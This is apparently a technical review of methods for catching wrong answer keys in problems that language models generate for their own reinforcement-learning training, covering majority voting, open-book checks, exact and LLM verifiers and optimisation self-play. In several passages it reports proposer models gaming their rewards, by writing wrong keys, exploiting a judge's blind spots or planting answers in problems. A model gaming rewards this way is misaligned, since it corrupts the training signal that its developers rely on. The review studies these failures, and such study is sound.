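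Waiting for the solver to improve corrects some wrong majority answers. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), a model trained on its own majority answers for 20 steps and then answered 134 hard problems it had not trained on. Of the 66 majority answers that were wrong before training, 13 became right, while 3 of the 68 right ones became wrong. Resampling alone would not produce this much improvement, but about four in five of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

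Longer training on majority answers can make the rewards less accurate. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that the share of attempts correctly given or denied a reward fell from near 95% to about 80% during such training, while the share of correct majority answers stayed around 70%. Rewards can be more accurate than the majority answers because a wrong majority answer still correctly denies a reward to other wrong answers. As the attempts become more alike, fewer of them differ from a wrong majority, so fewer wrong answers are denied a reward.

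The same feedback could affect OLR. Once OLR replaces a key, training rewards the majority answer, so if agreement grows further, that is no longer independent evidence that the answer is right. Pan and colleagues reduce the problem by having the model check the reasoning behind the majority answer and skipping the question unless most checks are positive. In their main example, this raised the share of correct majority answers from 75% to 88% during training.

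### Deleting the problem instead

Deleting a problem is more cautious than replacing its suspect answer. *Magistral* (2025), the technical report on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes a deletion rule for mathematics problems. Mistral first had an existing model attempt each problem 16 times and removed those it never solved or solved too often. It then trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest and had this stronger model attempt the entire original set, again 16 times per problem. After removing the easiest problems and those still unsolved, Mistral deleted any problem on which most attempts agreed on an answer that contradicted the key.

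The second pass was meant to save hard problems that the weaker model had failed. It reduced the set from 501,000 problems to 38,000, counting deletions of every kind. It probably deleted some sound problems too, because failing all 16 attempts is compatible with a pass rate of up to 17%.

Mistral applied the majority rule after removing every all-fail problem, whether or not the attempts agreed on an answer, so the rule could only catch problems on which at least one attempt had matched the key. If 12 of 16 attempts at the 10! problem end in 30 and one matches the wrong key of 60, the rule removes a problem that would have rewarded a wrong answer. But if the key is 30, 12 attempts share a misconception and answer 60, and 3 reach 30, the rule deletes a sound problem that could have corrected the misconception.

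When the majority answer is wrong, deleting the problem is safer than replacing its answer. Deletion loses one problem, which matters little if a proposer can write another, while replacement trains the solver on a wrong answer that most of its attempts already match. But the deleted problems are not a random sample, since the rule tends to remove those on which the solver is confidently wrong. Yang and colleagues did not compare OLR with this kind of deletion, so their experiments can't show which works better.

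Mistral deleted mathematics problems when every attempt failed, but for programming problems it replaced suspect answers. It ran the collected solutions to each problem on all the available tests and discarded tests on which the solutions disagreed too much. If the solutions agreed but none passed a test, Mistral assumed that the test was wrong and changed its expected output to the most common result. These solutions came with the problems rather than from the model in training, so their agreement was less likely to reflect that model's own errors.

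## Asking other solvers, or the same solver with the source in hand

A majority answer comes from the solver's own attempts, so it can't show whether a problem the solver always fails has a solution. A match with the answer key can show this if it comes from a different model, or from the same model after it reads the document on which the proposer based the problem.

In the invented collection of 1,000 problems from earlier, 435 remained unsolved after eight attempts, 200 of them flawed and 235 sound. Suppose another solver tries each of the 435 once and matches the key on 60% of the sound problems and 5% of the flawed ones. It matches on 141 sound problems and 10 flawed ones, so 93% of the matched problems are sound, compared with 54% of all 435. Its failures are less informative, since they include 190 flawed problems and 94 sound ones, which raises the flawed share only from 46% to 67%.

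The 93% figure holds only if the other solver rarely matches a wrong key. If it often makes the same mistakes as the proposer, and therefore matches the key on 30% of the flawed problems, only 70% of its successes are on sound problems.

### Rewarding the gap between two agents

This idea is older than language models that write their own exercises. In 2020 Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced PAIRED, a method for training agents in mazes and other environments that a generator designs. A generator that is rewarded whenever an agent fails can wall off the goal. PAIRED therefore trains two agents and rewards the generator for the difference between their scores. If a maze has no route to the goal, both agents score zero and the generator gets no reward. It also gets none when both agents do equally well, so it is rewarded only for mazes that one agent can solve and the other can't yet.

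Like the reward rule in *Absolute Zero*, this one gives no credit for a solvable maze that is too hard for every agent. Solving a maze is also better evidence that the problem is sound than matching an answer key is. Reaching the goal proves that a route exists, but a model can match a wrong key by repeating the error that produced it.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, use a similar reward for questions about images. They train a question writer, which can also have the image altered, and reward it when a target model's answer differs in meaning from the answer of a group of reference models. The group's answer replaces an answer key. They acknowledge that this assumes that a question is probably answerable if the reference models agree on it, and that the target is rarely right when all the reference models are wrong.

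In 20,000 tries, the trained writer exposed an error in a 3-billion-parameter target 91.1% of the time, compared with 21.4% for the same writer before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the correct answers for this test, and people rechecked the cases where the two models disagreed. The target therefore seems to have been wrong in most of the cases counted as errors, unless the stronger models made the same mistakes as the reference group. The reference models came from the same two model families as the targets, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

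### MathDuels: problems that models set for one another

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which 19 frontier models write mathematics problems for one another. Each model writes 30 problems with keys, revises them to make them harder, and attempts the problems of the other 18. A program compares the answers with the author's key. If every answer matches, the problem stands. If any answer fails to match, the problem goes through a further check:

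1. A verifier, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, receives the problem, the author's key, and every distinct answer with the reasoning behind it.
2. The verifier decides whether the problem has a unique, well-defined solution. If it doesn't, the benchmark drops the problem.
3. Otherwise the verifier picks the correct answer from the candidates, and this answer becomes the key.

One of the problems, written by the model Kimi-K2.5, is to count the subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 that contain no two numbers differing by 1, 2, 10 or 11. This is the same as choosing hours on a clock that are at least three apart. There are 1, 12, 42, 40 and 3 ways to choose zero, one, two, three and four such hours, or 98 in total. Kimi's answer key was 199, but sixteen models answered 98, and the verifier corrected the key. Without the correction, all sixteen right answers would have counted as failures.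 On a problem by DeepSeek-V3.2, fifteen of seventeen models gave the same correct answer, which differed from the key.

The verifier rejected 11 of the 570 problems, or 1.9%. Xu and colleagues don't report how many answer keys it replaced. In R-Zero's first round, 23.5% of questions were invalid, but R-Zero's proposer was a much smaller model. The scoring in MathDuels also discourages bad problems. Authors earn credit for difficulty, but a rejected problem earns none. A problem whose author gave the wrong key counts for at most the average difficulty of that author's correctly keyed problems.

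To test the verifier, Xu and colleagues repeated the check on 414 problems with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two verifiers agreed on whether to keep or drop a problem 97.5% of the time, which leaves about ten disagreements. The whole benchmark had only 11 rejections, so the verifiers may have agreed on very few of the problems to drop.

The verifiers agreed much better on answers. Among the problems both kept, they chose different answers to only two. Xu and colleagues worked through these two by hand and found that each verifier had been wrong once. Both errors disappeared when each verifier made two more attempts and took its most common answer. This check by hand, the only one they report, doesn't cover the 11 rejected problems or the hundreds on which the verifiers agreed, where any error common to both verifiers would have to be.

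The procedure has two other weaknesses. GPT-5.4 was also the highest-rated solver in the benchmark, so its answers were often among the candidates it judged. And because the verifier chooses from existing answers, it can't correct the answer key when neither the author nor any solver found the right answer, which is when an outside opinion would be most useful.

### A committee for mined failures

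Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, measured what happens when a model trains on its failures without such a check. From existing annotations of photographs, they generated 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions with opposite answers, such as whether a car is above a skateboard and whether it is below it. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images, contradicted at least one stored label in 22.2% of the pairs.

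One of the researchers then examined 100 such failures. The model was clearly wrong in 45, the label was wrong in 37, and the other 18 were ambiguous. The same person also checked a separate sample, drawn whether or not the model had failed, and disagreed with the labels on 16.6% of the pairs that had clear answers. Leaving the ambiguous cases out of the failures makes the two samples more comparable. The label was wrong in 37 of the remaining 82 failures, or 45%, which is nearly three times the rate in the sample that wasn't selected for failure.

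To filter the failures, Qi and Wang used Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash as judges. Each judge received the image and one question at a time, without the label or Qwen's answer, and answered yes, no or uncertain. Unlike the verifier in MathDuels, the judges therefore had no proposed answer to defend. A pair stayed in the training set only if at least two judges supported the label on each question.

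The committee kept 33.1% of the 45,430 failures it judged. Among the 100 failures the researcher had examined, it kept 30 of the 45 real errors, 4 of the 18 ambiguous pairs and 1 of the 37 wrong labels. Qi and Wang had used these 100 to calibrate the committee, so it may do worse on other failures.

They trained the model on 12,000 failures that had passed the committee and, for comparison, on 12,000 unchecked ones. The test set consisted of 747 new pairs that a person had labelled without seeing the stored labels or any model's answers.

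| Training data | All pairs | Spatial relations | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 87.4% | 66.7% | 88.7% |
| Unchecked failures | 80.8% | 96.2% | 37.8% |
| Failures that passed the committee | 92.4% | 96.8% | 79.7% |

The model learned spatial relations almost as well from the unchecked failures as from the checked ones, but it got much worse at handling negation. Its accuracy on negated questions about objects that weren't in the picture fell from 88.0% to 4.0%, because it had learned to answer from the wording instead of the image. The damage didn't show up on any of the benchmarks that Qi and Wang used during development. The committee did not prevent all of the damage, since the model also got worse at negation after training on checked failures.

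A control experiment suggests that correct labels mattered more than difficulty. A model trained on random pairs that had passed the same committee scored 92.0%, almost as high as the model trained on checked failures. Choosing failures for training did raise accuracy on other failures, by 8.5 percentage points.

The model's own confidence was a poor substitute for the committee. It ranked a wrongly labelled pair above a correctly labelled one only about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

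### Mistakes that models share

The committee discarded 15 of the 45 real errors in the audit. In 12 of these, most judges contradicted a label that the researcher had found correct. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so a judge that gets the same question wrong as Qwen gives the same answer as Qwen.

Independent mistakes would rarely produce so many cases. If each judge were independently wrong on 10% of questions, the majority would be wrong on 2.8% of them. At least one of the two questions in a pair would have a wrong majority about 5.5% of the time, or in two or three of the 45 pairs instead of 12. The judges must either make more errors than that on these images or tend to make them together. Both seem likely, because a picture that is unclear to one model is probably unclear to others.

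A committee removes the real errors that most of its members also make and keeps those that most of them avoid. Training on the failures it keeps can help a model catch up with the committee, but does little to correct the mistakes that models have in common.

Agreement between models also barely separated doubtful answer keys from sound ones in the audit of medical exams. A judge from another developer may help, but only to the extent that its training differs.

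Another solver can also be too weak. Eleven small models failed *MATH-Beyond* problems that stronger models then solved, and a twelfth small model would have added little evidence about those problems. If the original solver is a frontier model, there may be no stronger solver to try.

### The open-book test

Giving a solver the source document can take the place of using a stronger solver. When a proposer bases a question on a document, the system can have the same solver answer it with and without the document. A correct answer with the document shows that the answer key follows from the document. If every attempt without the document then fails, the question is more likely to be hard than flawed. If the attempt with the document fails too, the question may be flawed, or the solver may be unable to use the document.

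Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, built this test into a training loop for models that answer questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia articles. One model is both proposer and solver, and the loop begins with the answer:

1. The system picks an answer from a list of 50,000, for example "Castle Drogo".
2. The proposer searches for related facts and writes a question that leads to the answer. In this case it asked for the 20th-century castle in Devon designed by the architect who created the garden at Hestercombe House with Gertrude Jekyll.
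3. A model tries to answer the question from the proposer's search results, mixed with four unrelated documents. It can't search for anything else. If it misses the answer, the system discards the question.
4. The solver attempts each remaining question five times. It can search, but it doesn't receive the proposer's results.

The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so the proposer gets the maximum reward when all five attempts at a question fail. Without the third step, it would also get the maximum for a meaningless question.

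Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the open-book test. The untrained model's averages can be calculated from its scores on the individual benchmarks.

| Version | General questions | Questions that need several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Trained without the test | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Trained with the test, no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
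| Trained with the test, four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Trained with the test, seven unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the test, the model learned almost nothing from the loop. The last row shows that the test can also be too demanding. With seven unrelated documents, the reader became confused more often, and the score on multi-step questions fell slightly below the untrained model's.

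The share of questions that passed the test rose from near zero to about half during training. Lu and colleagues accept that the test also rejects some sound questions, because they consider wrong answer keys more harmful. They also found that the proposer almost stopped producing valid questions when it received a reward of −0.1 instead of 0 for each rejected question.

By default, the reader in the third step was a model with 32 billion parameters, which made the loop more efficient. When the solver is smaller, the reader has more skill as well as more information. The reader's success still suggests that the question is answerable, but not that the solver could answer it if given the documents.

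### Systems that judge or assume the answer

*SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model to search, but its check is a judgment instead of an attempt to answer. A frozen copy of the original model decides whether the question is valid, whether the proposer's search results support the key, and whether the chain of facts between them is logically sound. Approving a proposed answer is probably easier than finding it, so weak questions may pass more often than in an open-book attempt. The frozen copy also tries each question without tools, and the system discards those the copy gets right because they require no search.

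*WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes no such check. Its proposer reads a web page and writes questions with answer keys, and its solver answers without seeing the page. Before the solver's attempts, fixed rules remove malformed questions and keys that a program couldn't grade, but the system assumes that the page supports the key.

The three systems treat a question very differently if it passes their checks and then defeats every attempt.

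| System | Check before the solver's attempts | Proposer's reward if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Search Self-play | A model answers from the proposer's search results | 1, the maximum |
| SearchMaster | A model judges the question and its evidence | 0.2, compared with 0.1 for an invalid question |
| WIST | Rules about form | About 0.04, compared with −0.1 for a malformed question |

These rewards roughly match what each check can establish. Search Self-play has direct evidence that the question is answerable, so it can treat total failure as a sign of difficulty. SearchMaster gives a question on which every attempt fails only slightly more reward than an invalid one, and the same reward as a question that every attempt solves.

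WIST skips training on a page if the attempts at each of its questions either all succeed or all fail. Li and colleagues describe such pages as too easy, too hard or unreliable, but WIST cannot distinguish these cases. After such a result, WIST is also less likely to return to the page's topic, whether the topic is difficult but sound or its pages are bad.

Even so, WIST raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on mathematics and general reasoning from 33.3 to 43.1, compared with 40.6 for R-Zero. Basing questions on documents may therefore help even when nobody checks the answer keys against those documents, although the two systems also differ in other ways, including how they choose topics.

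### When the document supports a wrong key

An open-book success shows that a reader can get from the document to the key, but not that the key is the only correct answer. In one example from Lu and colleagues, the proposer received the answer "Otis Williams" and wrote the question "Temptations singer". The Temptations have had many singers, but the search results featured Williams, so a reader of those results could easily match the key. A solver searching on its own answered "David Ruffin" in one attempt, which the grader marked wrong, and "Otis Williams" in another.

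A proposer can exploit this weakness. If it has collected five biographies, it can generate the question "Who was born earliest?", which has a clear answer only among those five people. The unrelated documents are meant to prevent this, since a sixth biography could change the answer. But they are random, so they may contain no other plausible answer.

The document may also be wrong. Suppose a web page states that 10! has 60 divisors that are perfect squares, and the proposer uses that number as its answer key. A solver with the page copies 60, so the question passes the open-book test. A competent solver without the page derives the correct answer, 30, on all eight attempts and is marked wrong each time. The test treats this pattern as the sign of a hard but sound problem, and Search Self-play would give the proposer the maximum reward.

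Errors of this kind are more likely on the open web than in a curated collection. With a 3-billion-parameter model, WIST scored 24.5, slightly below the 25.2 of SPICE, a similar system that uses a curated collection. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to noise in web pages, which affects small models more. Filtering the pages thoroughly raised WIST's average scores by 0.5 to 1.7 points over basic cleaning.

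For a question like the one about Castle Drogo, another document can expose the mistake, but for a mathematics problem the reader would have to check the page's calculation, which requires the skill to solve the problem without the page.

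## Verifier-backed problem generation: checking validity before rewarding difficulty

For some kinds of mathematics, a short calculation can confirm an answer that is hard to find, so a system can test a problem's answer key without a document or a second solver. Lai and colleagues, whose proposer wrote the 10! problem, use such a test to fix a fault in the proposer's reward. They call their method verifier-backed hard problem generation (VHG).

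The fault arises when a proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's pass rate. One of their proposers writes integrals together with their answers, and only 30.6% of its answers were correct at the start of its reinforcement learning. The solver's pass rate on the problems with correct answers was 36.2%, so those problems would receive an average reward of 0.64 under this rule. A problem whose given answer no attempt matches would receive a reward of 1, so GRPO would train the proposer to write wrong answers.

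VHG multiplies the reward by the verifier's verdict:

R = V · (1 − p̂)

Here p̂ is the share of the solver's attempts that match the key, and V is 1 if the verifier accepts the problem and its key, and 0 otherwise. The verifier runs first, and the solver attempts only the problems that pass. The table compares this reward with the simple rule and with the rule in *Absolute Zero*, which gives no reward when every attempt fails.

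| Problem | Successes in 8 attempts | 1 minus pass rate | *Absolute Zero* | VHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and easy | 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sound and hard | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Sound but out of reach | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong key, never matched | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only VHG treats the last two problems differently, and it can do so only as well as the verifier can.

### Checking an integral by differentiating the answer

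An indefinite integral asks for a function F whose derivative is a given function f. VHG's proposer receives a seed function and uses it to write both f and F. From the seed −1/x, for example, it produced the problem

∫ (sin(ln x) − cos(ln x)) / x² dx

(for positive x). One way to get there is to multiply the seed by sin(ln x), which gives F(x) = −sin(ln x)/x, and then differentiate. To check the pair, the verifier differentiates F again. The quotient rule gives

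F′(x) = −[x · cos(ln x) · (1/x) − sin(ln x)] / x² = (sin(ln x) − cos(ln x)) / x²

This equals f, so the verifier accepts. SymPy, the symbolic mathematics library, does the differentiation and the comparison without a language model.

Suppose the proposer had made a sign error and written −sin(ln x) − cos(ln x) above the x². The new integral still has an answer, cos(ln x)/x, which a capable solver would find on all eight attempts. None of those attempts would match the key, so the simple rule would give the proposer the maximum reward. VHG would give no reward, because the derivative of the key no longer equals the integrand.

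A program can differentiate any sum, product or composition of functions by applying a fixed rule for each. Integration has no general rule for products, so a solver has to find a suitable substitution or recognize where the integrand came from. Some simple-looking functions, such as sin(x)/x, have no antiderivative that can be written with the usual functions. A proposer that starts from F and differentiates it avoids posing such problems, because F is already an answer.

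It can also hide its tracks. The prompt that Lai and colleagues used to collect example problems from a stronger model shows how. It multiplies arcsin(x) by √(1 − x²), and the derivative of the product is

1 − x · arcsin(x)/√(1 − x²)

The 1 in the derivative would make the original function easier to guess, so the example removes it by subtracting x from that function. The solver receives only −x · arcsin(x)/√(1 − x²).

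This verifier rarely accepts a wrong answer. When the team used the same kind of check to prepare a test set, they deliberately altered the correct answers, and the check accepted none of the altered versions. It may reject some correct pairs if SymPy fails to recognize that two expressions are equal, but that only discards a valid problem and doesn't train the solver on a wrong answer. Of the six causes of total failure listed for the 10! problem, an exact check rules out a wrong answer key, and an integral has no wording that could omit a condition. A valid integral can still get eight zeros because of a grader that misreads the solver's answer, a length limit or a misconception.

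### Validity first, then difficulty

Over 200 training steps, the proposer learned the two halves of its task one after the other.

| Training step | Valid share of problems | Solver's pass rate on valid problems | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6% | 36.2% | 0.20 |
| 50 | 65.2% | 42.0% | 0.38 |
| 200 | 75.5% | 17.6% | 0.62 |

The last column is the valid share multiplied by 1 minus the pass rate, and it helps explain the order. At step 0, raising the valid share by one percentage point added about twice as much reward as lowering the pass rate by one point (0.0064 against 0.0031). By step 50, lowering the pass rate added slightly more (0.0065 against 0.0058), and at step 200 raising the valid share did (0.0082 against 0.0076). Between steps 50 and 200, the share of problems that were valid and had a pass rate of at most 0.3 rose from 27.5% to 58.5%.

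The check doesn't prevent repetition. Among 249 valid integrals that Lai and colleagues sampled during the first of three rounds of training, only 102 were distinct. Some repetition is natural, since the proposer wrote ten problems from each seed, but the supply of new problems is smaller than you would expect from the validity rate of 75.5%.

### Valid integrals with no success in ten attempts

After each round, the solver attempted each of the proposer's candidates ten times. Integrals that passed the exact check but that the solver never solved made up 4.6% of all candidates in the first round, 7.0% in the second and 8.7% in the third. The exact check removes the usual doubt about whether the answer key for these problems is correct. R-Zero can't produce such problems, because Huang and colleagues take the key from the solver's own vote.

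Most problems with no successful attempt were probably still flawed, even though the proposer was trained to avoid wrong keys. In an earlier version of the paper, 46.0% of VHG's candidates had no success in ten attempts, while valid problems without a success made up only 6.1% of candidates (1,144 of 18,663). If both figures describe the same candidates, only about 13% of the all-fail problems had a correct key. The valid share also fell almost steadily as problems became harder, which Lai and colleagues attribute to the proposer making more mistakes when it writes complicated problems.

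Ten failures are consistent with a pass rate of up to 26%, so some of the valid problems went unsolved only by chance. Chance can't explain all of them, though, because 500 of the hard integrals were also challenging for Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The model that wrote the integrals had only 4 billion parameters, but it didn't need to be better at integration than the larger models because it started with the answer and derived the question from it.

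Difficulty of this kind isn't always interesting. In one problem that the solver never solved, the answer is the seed function multiplied by ln x, and the integrand is the derivative of that product, with the three terms from the product rule left unsimplified. In another, the multiplier is the cube root of x + 1. Such an integrand is long and ugly, but a solver that recognizes the pattern can read off the answer. The exact check guarantees that the problem has a correct answer key, but not that it teaches much.

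The solver doesn't learn from these problems in any case, because VHG trains it only on accepted problems with measured pass rates from 0.1 to 0.9. The proposer therefore earns its highest reward for problems that VHG leaves out of the solver's training. If the proposer fully maximized its reward, it would supply no training data. VHG is far from that point, and the problems it sets aside can still be used to test stronger models or kept for a better solver.

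### What the solver gained

Lai and colleagues measured progress on three sets of integrals. Two come from AntiderivBench, which draws on the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. One has 66 problems from the competition, and the other has 177 from its qualifying round. The third set, which they call the Stress Test, has 532 problems from advanced textbooks and websites. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were correct.

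| Training | Competition | Qualifier | Stress Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B-Base) | 28.8 | 52.5 | 43.3 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 30.5 | 62.0 | 51.0 |
| Plain GRPO | 38.8 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Plain GRPO with the proposer's starting examples | 42.9 | 66.6 | 57.4 |
| VHG, one round | 45.4 | 69.4 | 64.7 |
| VHG, three rounds | 51.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 |

VHG improved in every round, while R-Zero gained almost nothing after its first and stayed below plain GRPO. With eight attempts per problem, R-Zero's third-round solver solved 55.5% of the competition problems at least once, compared with 57.0% for the untrained model and 71.4% for VHG's third-round solver. VHG's solver also improved more than R-Zero's on five benchmarks outside integration.

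The comparison with R-Zero doesn't isolate the verifier's effect. VHG's proposer starts from human-written seeds and 400 example problems written by a stronger model, and its solver also trains on collected problems, whereas R-Zero starts with no data. Lai and colleagues say they compare the two as complete systems. Plain GRPO with the starting examples is a fairer baseline because it had access to the same outside help. VHG beat it by about 8 to 10 percentage points on each set after three rounds, which is good evidence that the generated problems themselves were useful.

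### A language model as the verifier

Few subjects have a check as cheap as differentiation. For general mathematics, VHG replaces SymPy with a language model that acts as a judge. The proposer receives an easy problem from the MATH collection, one that the untrained solver answers correctly at least three quarters of the time, and writes a harder relative with a full solution. Fixed rules first remove malformed outputs, copies of the seed and solutions without exactly one final answer. The judge then sees both problems with both solutions and decides five points:

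- whether the new problem is clear and has enough information
- whether its solution is correct
- whether the final answer covers everything the problem asks for
- whether the problem is still related to the seed
- whether it is more than a trivial copy

The verifier accepts only if the judge answers yes to all five.

One problem from this version asks for the volume of the solid formed by the vectors v that satisfy v·v = v·a + v·b + v·c, where a = (1, 2, 3), b = (4, −1, 2) and c = (6, 5, −1). The seed had a single vector on the right side. Adding the three vectors gives (11, 6, 4) and turns the problem back into the seed. The equation describes a sphere with radius √173/2 and volume 173√173·π/6. The untrained solver never got this right. The vectors form only the surface of the sphere, so a judge has to decide whether "solid" is a flaw or a harmless imprecision that the seed shares, a decision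 that checking with SymPy doesn't involve.

GPT-5.4 runs a second check on the problems before the solver trains on them. According to the earlier version of the paper, the trained proposer wrote 400,000 outputs, of which 107,398 remained after applying the rules, removing duplicates and filtering by the pass band. GPT-5.4 examined 46,080 of these and accepted 20,670, or 44.9%. The solver had matched the answer key of every rejected problem at least once in ten attempts. GPT-5.4 rejected some problems only because they were too close to the seed or too far from it, but the rejection rate is another reason not to treat a single success as proof that a problem is sound.

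A smaller share of the hard problems was kept. Of the 2,129 candidates that the solver found hard, 100 (4.7%) made it into the final set of challenge problems. This is not a validity rate, because the selection also removed duplicates and 100 may have been a target. Still, it fits the pattern in the integrals, where the valid share fell as difficulty rose.

Across eight benchmarks, VHG raised the share of correct attempts from 56.8% to 69.0%, compared with 67.6% for plain GRPO and 66.2% for R-Zero's best round. Its lead over plain GRPO was 1.4 percentage points, against 8 to 12 on the integrals. R-Zero did slightly better than VHG on GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, and plain GRPO did slightly better on the 2024 AIME. The judge's mistakes may partly explain VHG's smaller lead, but the subject may also have contributed, since plain GRPO already had plenty of good human-written problems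 to learn from.

### What a proposer could exploit in a judge

With an exact verifier, the proposer can't raise its reward by writing wrong keys. With a judge, it can, if it finds errors that the judge overlooks. Let a be the chance that the judge accepts a certain kind of flawed problem and b the chance that it accepts a sound one. If no attempt ever matches the flawed problem's key, that problem earns a on average, and a sound problem with pass rate p earns b(1 − p). The flawed kind pays better when

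a > b(1 − p)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of sound problems and 10% of flawed ones. A sound problem with a pass rate of 0.5 earns an average reward of 0.45, and a typical flawed one earns 0.10, so the reward favors sound problems. But the 10% is an average over many kinds of flaw. If the judge accepts one kind 80% of the time, problems of that kind earn 0.80 on average, and training will eventually lead the proposer to write more of them. The judge's average error rate then rises even though the judge hasn't changed.

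A missing condition is a likely example of such a flaw. In the version of the 10! problem where the proposer forgot the word "even", the answer key is 24, and the solution explains that an even square needs an exponent of at least 2 on the prime 2. A judge that reads this solution beside the question may supply the missing word without noticing. The solver sees only the question and answers 30. The engineers who validated the repairs to SWE-Bench Pro avoided this by working from the text alone, and a judge could do the same by attempting the problem before it sees the key. If the problem is too hard for the judge, though, its attempt will also fail, and that failure won't show whether the problem is flawed or just hard.

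VHG's prompts block some of the easier exploits. The judge must reject any problem whose intended answer is "no solution", "undefined" or similar, which stops the proposer from writing contradictory problems and giving the contradiction as the answer. This rule also excludes legitimate problems with such answers. The proposer must keep its solution under 300 words and leave out remarks about having checked its own work, since these might influence the judge. Lai and colleagues still warn that the judge can accept subtle errors and problems with missing information, and they claim exact validity only for the integrals.

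The Chinese company MiniMax drew a similar lesson from training a model to write proofs with another model as the grader. *MaxProof* reports that training amplified the grader's errors and eventually collapsed. MiniMax now prioritizes preventing false acceptances over average accuracy, even if the grader rejects more correct proofs. When checking generated problems, however, a strict judge, like R-Quest's solver, would probably reject many of the hardest sound ones.

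### Rewriting a problem that the solver has solved

A system can avoid having to check a new answer by generating problems that keep a known one. *Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this, called self-play with variational problem synthesis (SvS). It starts with human-written problems that have known answers and picks those the solver gets right only occasionally. The same model then writes a new problem from one of its own correct solutions. Because the solution contains the information in the original problem, the new problem should have the same answer.

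Working from a correct solution to the 10! problem, the model might ask how many numbers of the form 2^a·3^b·5^c, with a, b and c even, divide 10!. The answer is still 30. But it might instead ask how many perfect squares greater than 1 divide 10!, which makes the answer 29. A competent solver would then be marked wrong on every attempt, because the answer key is still 30.

Total failure is more suspicious for a rewritten problem than for a brand-new one, since the solver has already solved the original. If the solver's pass rate on the original was 0.25 and the rewrite is equally hard, all eight attempts fail only 10% of the time. If one rewrite in five changes the answer, and no attempt at those rewrites matches the key, about 71% of the all-fail rewrites would be flawed. With an original pass rate of 0.125, that share drops to 42%, because eight failures on a sound rewrite are more likely.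 SvS deliberately chooses problems with low pass rates, for which total failure is weaker evidence of a flaw. A sound rewrite can also be harder than the original, which weakens the evidence further.

SvS doesn't try to separate these cases. It gives the model a negative reward for writing a problem that no attempt solves, and the same for one that every attempt solves. Liang and colleagues first rewarded any rewrite with at least one matching attempt, but the model exploited this by putting hints, or even the answer itself, into the problems. A model can exploit VHG's simple rule in the opposite way, by making problems impossible. The final version of SvS rewards only rewrites with a moderate pass rate. Discarding a sound rewrite loses little, because the original problem remains in the training set.

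An error in an old key could spread to several new problems. If the 10! problem had come with the key 60, an attempt that mishandled the prime 7 would count as correct, and the model would write new problems from it. A rewrite faithful to the original would have the true answer 30 but inherit the key 60, and the solver would earn a reward whenever it repeated the mistake.

SvS worked well on competition problems. After SvS training on the DAPO collection, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 70.8% of the 2024 AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training on the same collection. Giving the ordinary method as many problems and solutions as SvS closed only part of the gap. However, the SvS model did worse on several benchmarks with answers other than whole numbers, probably because the DAPO problems and their rewrites all had whole-number answers. Adding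 8,000 problems with more varied answers removed most of this weakness.

*SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system from the same team, uses repeated failure to decide what the solver should practise. It first trains a model on human-written problems and marks as weaknesses those on which the model's accuracy never reaches 50% and tends to fall over time. A problem with an active wrong key can meet both conditions. As a solver learns to handle the prime 7, it will reach the key of 60 less often, so its measured accuracy will fall even though it is improving.

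SwS limits the damage from a wrong answer key by extracting only the failed problem's concepts, such as prime factors and divisors. A larger model then writes new problems about them. Other models rate these problems for solvability, and a separate reasoning model answers each one several times. If fewer than half of its answers agree, SwS drops the problem as too complex or possibly unsolvable. Of the rest, it keeps those that the solver in training gets right between 25% and 75% of the time. A wrong key in the original collection therefore leads to some unnecessary practice on a topic the solver already knows, but SwS doesn't carry the wrong answer over to the new problems.

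## Optimisation self-play: valid problems that still get no correct attempt

An integral's formula states the whole problem, so VHG's exact check covers all of it. Many practical problems start as a description in ordinary language, and a program can check only their formal version. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OPT-Zero, a training loop for such problems. Each problem is to find the best plan under given limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make.

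### From a story to an optimal value

OPT-Zero uses one model, Qwen3-8B-Base in the main experiment, as both proposer and solver. One of its first problems was about a factory that makes two products, A and B. A unit of A earns $5 and takes 2 units of raw material and 4 hours of labor. A unit of B earns $4 and takes 3 units of material and 2 hours. The factory has 120 units of material and 100 hours of labor. If it makes a units of A and b units of B, the task is to maximize 5a + 4b subject to 2a + 3b ≤ 120, 4a + 2b ≤ 100 and a, b ≥ 0. This is a linear program because the objective and the limits are all linear. OPT-Zero also allows problems whose variables must be whole numbers.

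The proposer writes the formal model, a story that describes it, and code that solves it. The system then processes each problem as follows.

1. A parser reads the formal model and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial optimization program. (Such programs are also known as solvers, but "solver" here still means the language model.) If Gurobi finds the optimum within 60 seconds, that value becomes the key. For the factory it is 177.5, from 7.5 units of A and 35 of B.
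2. The solver sees only the story and makes eight attempts, each with its own formal model and code. An attempt succeeds if its code prints a value within 1% of the key.
3. The system keeps problems with one to seven successes and trains the solver on a selection of them with GRPO.

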